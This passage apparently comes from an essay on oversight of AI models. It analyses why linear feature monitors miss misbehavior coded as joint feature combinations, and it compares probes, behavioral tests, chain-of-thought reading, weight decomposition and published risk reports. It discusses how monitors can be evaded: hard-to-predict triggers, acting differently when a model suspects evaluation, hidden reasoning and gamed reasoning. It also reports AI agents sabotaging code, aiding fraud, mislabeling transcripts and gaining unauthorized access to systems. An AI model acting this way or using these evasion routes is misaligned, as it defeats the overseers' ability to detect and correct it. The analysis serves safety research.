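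Imagine 1,000 such models, of which 100 misbehave. If a fifth of these are jointly coded, the monitor misses all 20 of them and 4 of the other 80. The 900 harmless models also get clean readings, so 24 of the 924 models with clean readings misbehave, or 2.6 percent. If the jointly coded share is $q$, the monitor's overall miss rate is $m = q + 0.05(1-q)$, and Bayes's rule gives

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.1\,m}{0.1\,m + 0.9}.$$

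| Jointly coded share | Chance of bad behavior after a clean reading | Same, if the monitor caught every linearly coded case |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The remaining risk depends heavily on the share of cases that are jointly coded, which is unknown. The risk is ten times as high if half of cases are jointly coded as it is if none are. If a fifth are, even a perfect linear monitor would only reduce the risk from 2.6 to 2.2 percent.

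Repeated readings can help only with the linearly coded cases. If the monitor's misses on those cases are independent across readings, a second reading reduces the 4 missed cases to 0.2 on average, but the 20 jointly coded cases remain. Even a thousand clean readings therefore give no more assurance than one from a perfect linear monitor.

An overseer who is unsure what share of misbehaving models are jointly coded can use the average of the plausible values. If 0 and 50 percent seem equally likely, the average is 25 percent and the remaining risk is 3.1 percent. The training experiments give some guidance on the share. Long parities of balanced, unrelated features are unlikely to arise by accident, but an XOR of two features is easy enough to learn. Selection matters too. If a developer discards every model that the monitor flags, the share rises from 20 to 83 percent, because 20 of the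 24 misbehaving models that remain are jointly coded.

### The worst case, and whether training comes near it

Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient probe can predict a trigger that behaves like a pseudorandom function. This limit also applies to nonlinear probes, because the rule is hard to learn from examples even for a probe that could represent it.

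The argument is less convincing for probes that read activations. It assumes that anyone could compute the activations from the input, but they also depend on the model's weights, which contain the rule. Once the model has evaluated the trigger, a probe may be able to read the result. If the trigger decides between two tokens, the last layer must contain the result in linear form. The limit therefore applies most clearly to an overseer who wants to know in advance which inputs will cause the behavior.

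Haralambiev also argues that ordinary safety training pushes models toward this worst case. Training that rewards coherent reasoning might favor a model that believes its harmful behavior is right over one that knows it is deceiving people. Such a model would have no inner conflict for a probe to detect, and it could use its written reasoning to compute a complicated rule.

The evidence comes from small open models that give hostile answers to one kind of harmless question. One version answers without explanation, while another first writes that its hostility protects the user. In the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, a mean-difference probe for dangerous intent flagged 96 percent of the first version's cases and 21 percent of the second's, which is less than the 33 percent it flagged for the original, non-hostile model.

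A second probe, applied just before the answer, flagged every case from the version without explanations and none from the version with them. On this probe's scale, deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, but the version that justified itself scored 10.05. A score so far past the honest end suggests that these activations were unlike any used to build the probe, so it is hard to interpret as a sign of sincere belief. When the researcher supplied a paraphrased justification, the probe flagged every case.

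Neither probe was tested on a trigger that was hard to predict. The topic of the question triggered the hostility, and a probe for that topic would probably have detected the trigger. The experiment shows that a probe for inner conflict can miss a harmful model, which is a different problem from detecting a pseudorandom trigger or a parity.

Haralambiev considers the objection that earlier hardness results assume someone deliberately builds the worst case, which gradient descent has no tendency to do. He replies that pressure for coherence could also produce the worst case, but concedes that the true complexity of such triggers is an open question. He also points to 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that became misaligned during reinforcement learning often misbehaved only in some contexts and seemed truly aligned in others. MacDiarmid and colleagues considered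 these models less concerning because they were incoherent, but Haralambiev suggests that they could be an early stage of coherent misalignment.

Learning theory supports the objection. Gradient descent is an efficient learning method, so it cannot learn a rule from examples if no efficient method can. Training could still arrive at a complicated rule that nobody specified and outsiders would struggle to predict, but these experiments do not show this happening. The worst case rules out a guarantee that covers every possible model, and it matters most where someone may have planted a behavior. It is little help in estimating how many accidental behaviors are jointly coded.

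### Intervening on groups of features

The rest of the overseer's evidence has to come from checks that do not rely on sparse features. A feature monitor can miss a behavior because the information is not linearly readable at the monitored layer, because the dictionary has no latent for it, or because only a combination of latents matters. Some of these other checks can catch behaviors missed for any of the three reasons.

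Flipping features one at a time and rerunning the model finds every member of a parity, but it can miss a rule that requires two features to be on together. Flipping pairs as well catches such rules. With 30 candidate features, this takes one starting run, 30 single flips and 435 double flips, or 466 runs in total. With 1,000 candidates, the pairs alone take about half a million runs.

What this check can catch depends on whether the overseer changes latents or edits the prompt. Changing latents can expose only combinations of features in the dictionary. Editing the prompt requires no dictionary or linear probe, so it also works when a latent is missing or the information is not linearly readable, but the overseer has to guess which circumstances to vary.

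### Testing behavior

Behavioral tests depend only on what the model does, so they can catch all three kinds of miss. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran frontier models as autonomous agents in high-stakes simulations. The models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabeled transcripts in ways that would affect later outcomes. Mislabeling is a particular problem for monitors, because developers often train them on data labeled by models.

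A test reveals a behavior only if it includes the circumstances that cause it, and random samples can miss a rare combination. Choosing the combinations deliberately is far more efficient. For 30 on-off circumstances, eight well-chosen jobs are enough to include all four combinations of every pair. If some combination of two circumstances always makes a model sabotage its work, at least one of the eight jobs will trigger the sabotage. The overseer still has to notice it and work out which pair caused it.

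An overseer cannot easily vary whether the model believes it is being tested. A model that misbehaves only when it thinks the work is real could pass all eight jobs. When the independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the assessment.

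### Reading the chain of thought

A model's written reasoning can also expose all three kinds of miss, if the model writes down what it is doing. If the coding model writes "the client is a ministry and nobody will review this", an overseer doesn't need to find either feature in the activations. Levine notes that current safety practice depends on this text. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened.

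This check is getting weaker because newer models are getting better at reasoning without writing anything down. Training can also make the written reasoning less informative, because a model that is graded on its reasoning as well as its answers may learn to write reasoning that earns a good grade. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, lists exposing the chain of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot" among the practices it covers.

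Developers track how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview assesses "opaque reasoning" and "secret keeping" as capabilities relevant to risk. In another risk report, Anthropic bases one claim partly on models having limited opaque reasoning.

These limits protect less against joint dependence than against elaborate schemes. A model may need text to plan a long deception, but a network can compute an XOR in a single hidden layer. The coding model could therefore combine two facts about a job and decide to sabotage it without extended reasoning.

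### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Sparse autoencoders break down activations, which exist only while a model is processing an input. *Weight decomposition* instead breaks down the model's weights, ideally into simple parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. Sharkey and colleagues explain that the network's own components are a poor starting point because single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to span multiple layers. In 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a method that searches for parts that add up to the original weights, and tested it on toy networks.

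This approach is promising because a rule is present in the weights even when it is inactive. Let $a$ be 1 if the coding model's client is a government agency, and $b$ be 1 if the code will run unsupervised. A network can compute their XOR with one ReLU unit:

$$a + b - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

On a supervised job for a private client, $a$ and $b$ are both 0, the unit is off, and the activations show no trace of the rule, but the weight of −2 is still there. An analyst who finds it and knows what $a$ and $b$ stand for can tell that the two features cancel when both are on, even without having seen any sabotage.

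In principle, weight decomposition can therefore detect a combination of features without requiring a latent or a linear readout for the behavior. In a large model, though, the analyst has to work out which features each part reads, and the computation may be spread across many units. Methods that select parts by their effect on sampled inputs could also miss a rule that none of those inputs triggers.

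### How current safety assessments use internal readings

Published safety assessments mostly use internal readings as supporting evidence. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists exploratory interpretability as one of several reasons to think the model could not have undermined its own alignment assessment. The others include the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, tests of whether it could hide messages in ordinary text, and exercises with models researchers deliberately made to misbehave.

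The system cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 give a larger role to internal readings made with tools that describe activations in words. To turn the lowest score on the Mythos 5.2 scale into a probability, an overseer would need to know how often the tool misses a state that is present.

The *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight the company relies on. Much of the report's case depends on this claim, because a lack of observed misalignment is reassuring only if a misaligned model would have trouble hiding it.

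In the report, Anthropic judges that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. For misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, which includes cases of joint dependence, it claims only that the expected harm is low. It acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that its models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

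Overseers have recently missed some problems for reasons unrelated to how models represent information. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes another miss. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems, and found three. An AI agent that helped select the transcripts had overlooked a set in which Claude also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further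 incidents of similar severity. In the worked example, unread transcripts have the same effect as jointly coded cases, because a better detector does not help with either.

In METR's latest review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

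The review was lightweight, as Jurkovic and colleagues acknowledge, and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing. If reassurance rests mainly on the models' limited capability, it will weaken as models improve and depend more on monitors and tests whose miss rates are unknown.

Outsiders cannot easily estimate these miss rates. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

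### Feature monitors as one layer among several

Feature monitors can still be useful. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both pair their probes with a language model, and the worked example supports using a probe as one part of a larger system.

Suppose a behavioral test catches half of all misbehaving models, however they code the behavior. Used alone, it leaves 50 misbehaving models among the 950 that pass, or 5.3 percent. If a fifth of cases are jointly coded, adding the linear monitor leaves 12 among 912, or 1.3 percent. If half are jointly coded, adding it still reduces the risk to 2.8 percent. The monitor also takes little enough compute to run on every input, unlike most other checks.

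An alarm is also much stronger evidence than a clean reading. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless models, it would flag 9 of them along with 76 misbehaving ones. A flagged model would then have an 89 percent chance of misbehaving, up from 10 percent before the reading.

These benefits depend on the layers missing different cases. If the behavioral test caught half of the linearly coded cases but only a tenth of the jointly coded ones, because it rarely included the right combination of circumstances, 20 misbehaving models would remain among 920, or 2.2 percent. That is the same rate as with a perfect linear monitor and no behavioral test. An overseer who already has a good linear monitor therefore gains most from tests that deliberately vary combinations of circumstances. A second linear monitor could catch at most the four linearly coded cases that the first one missed.
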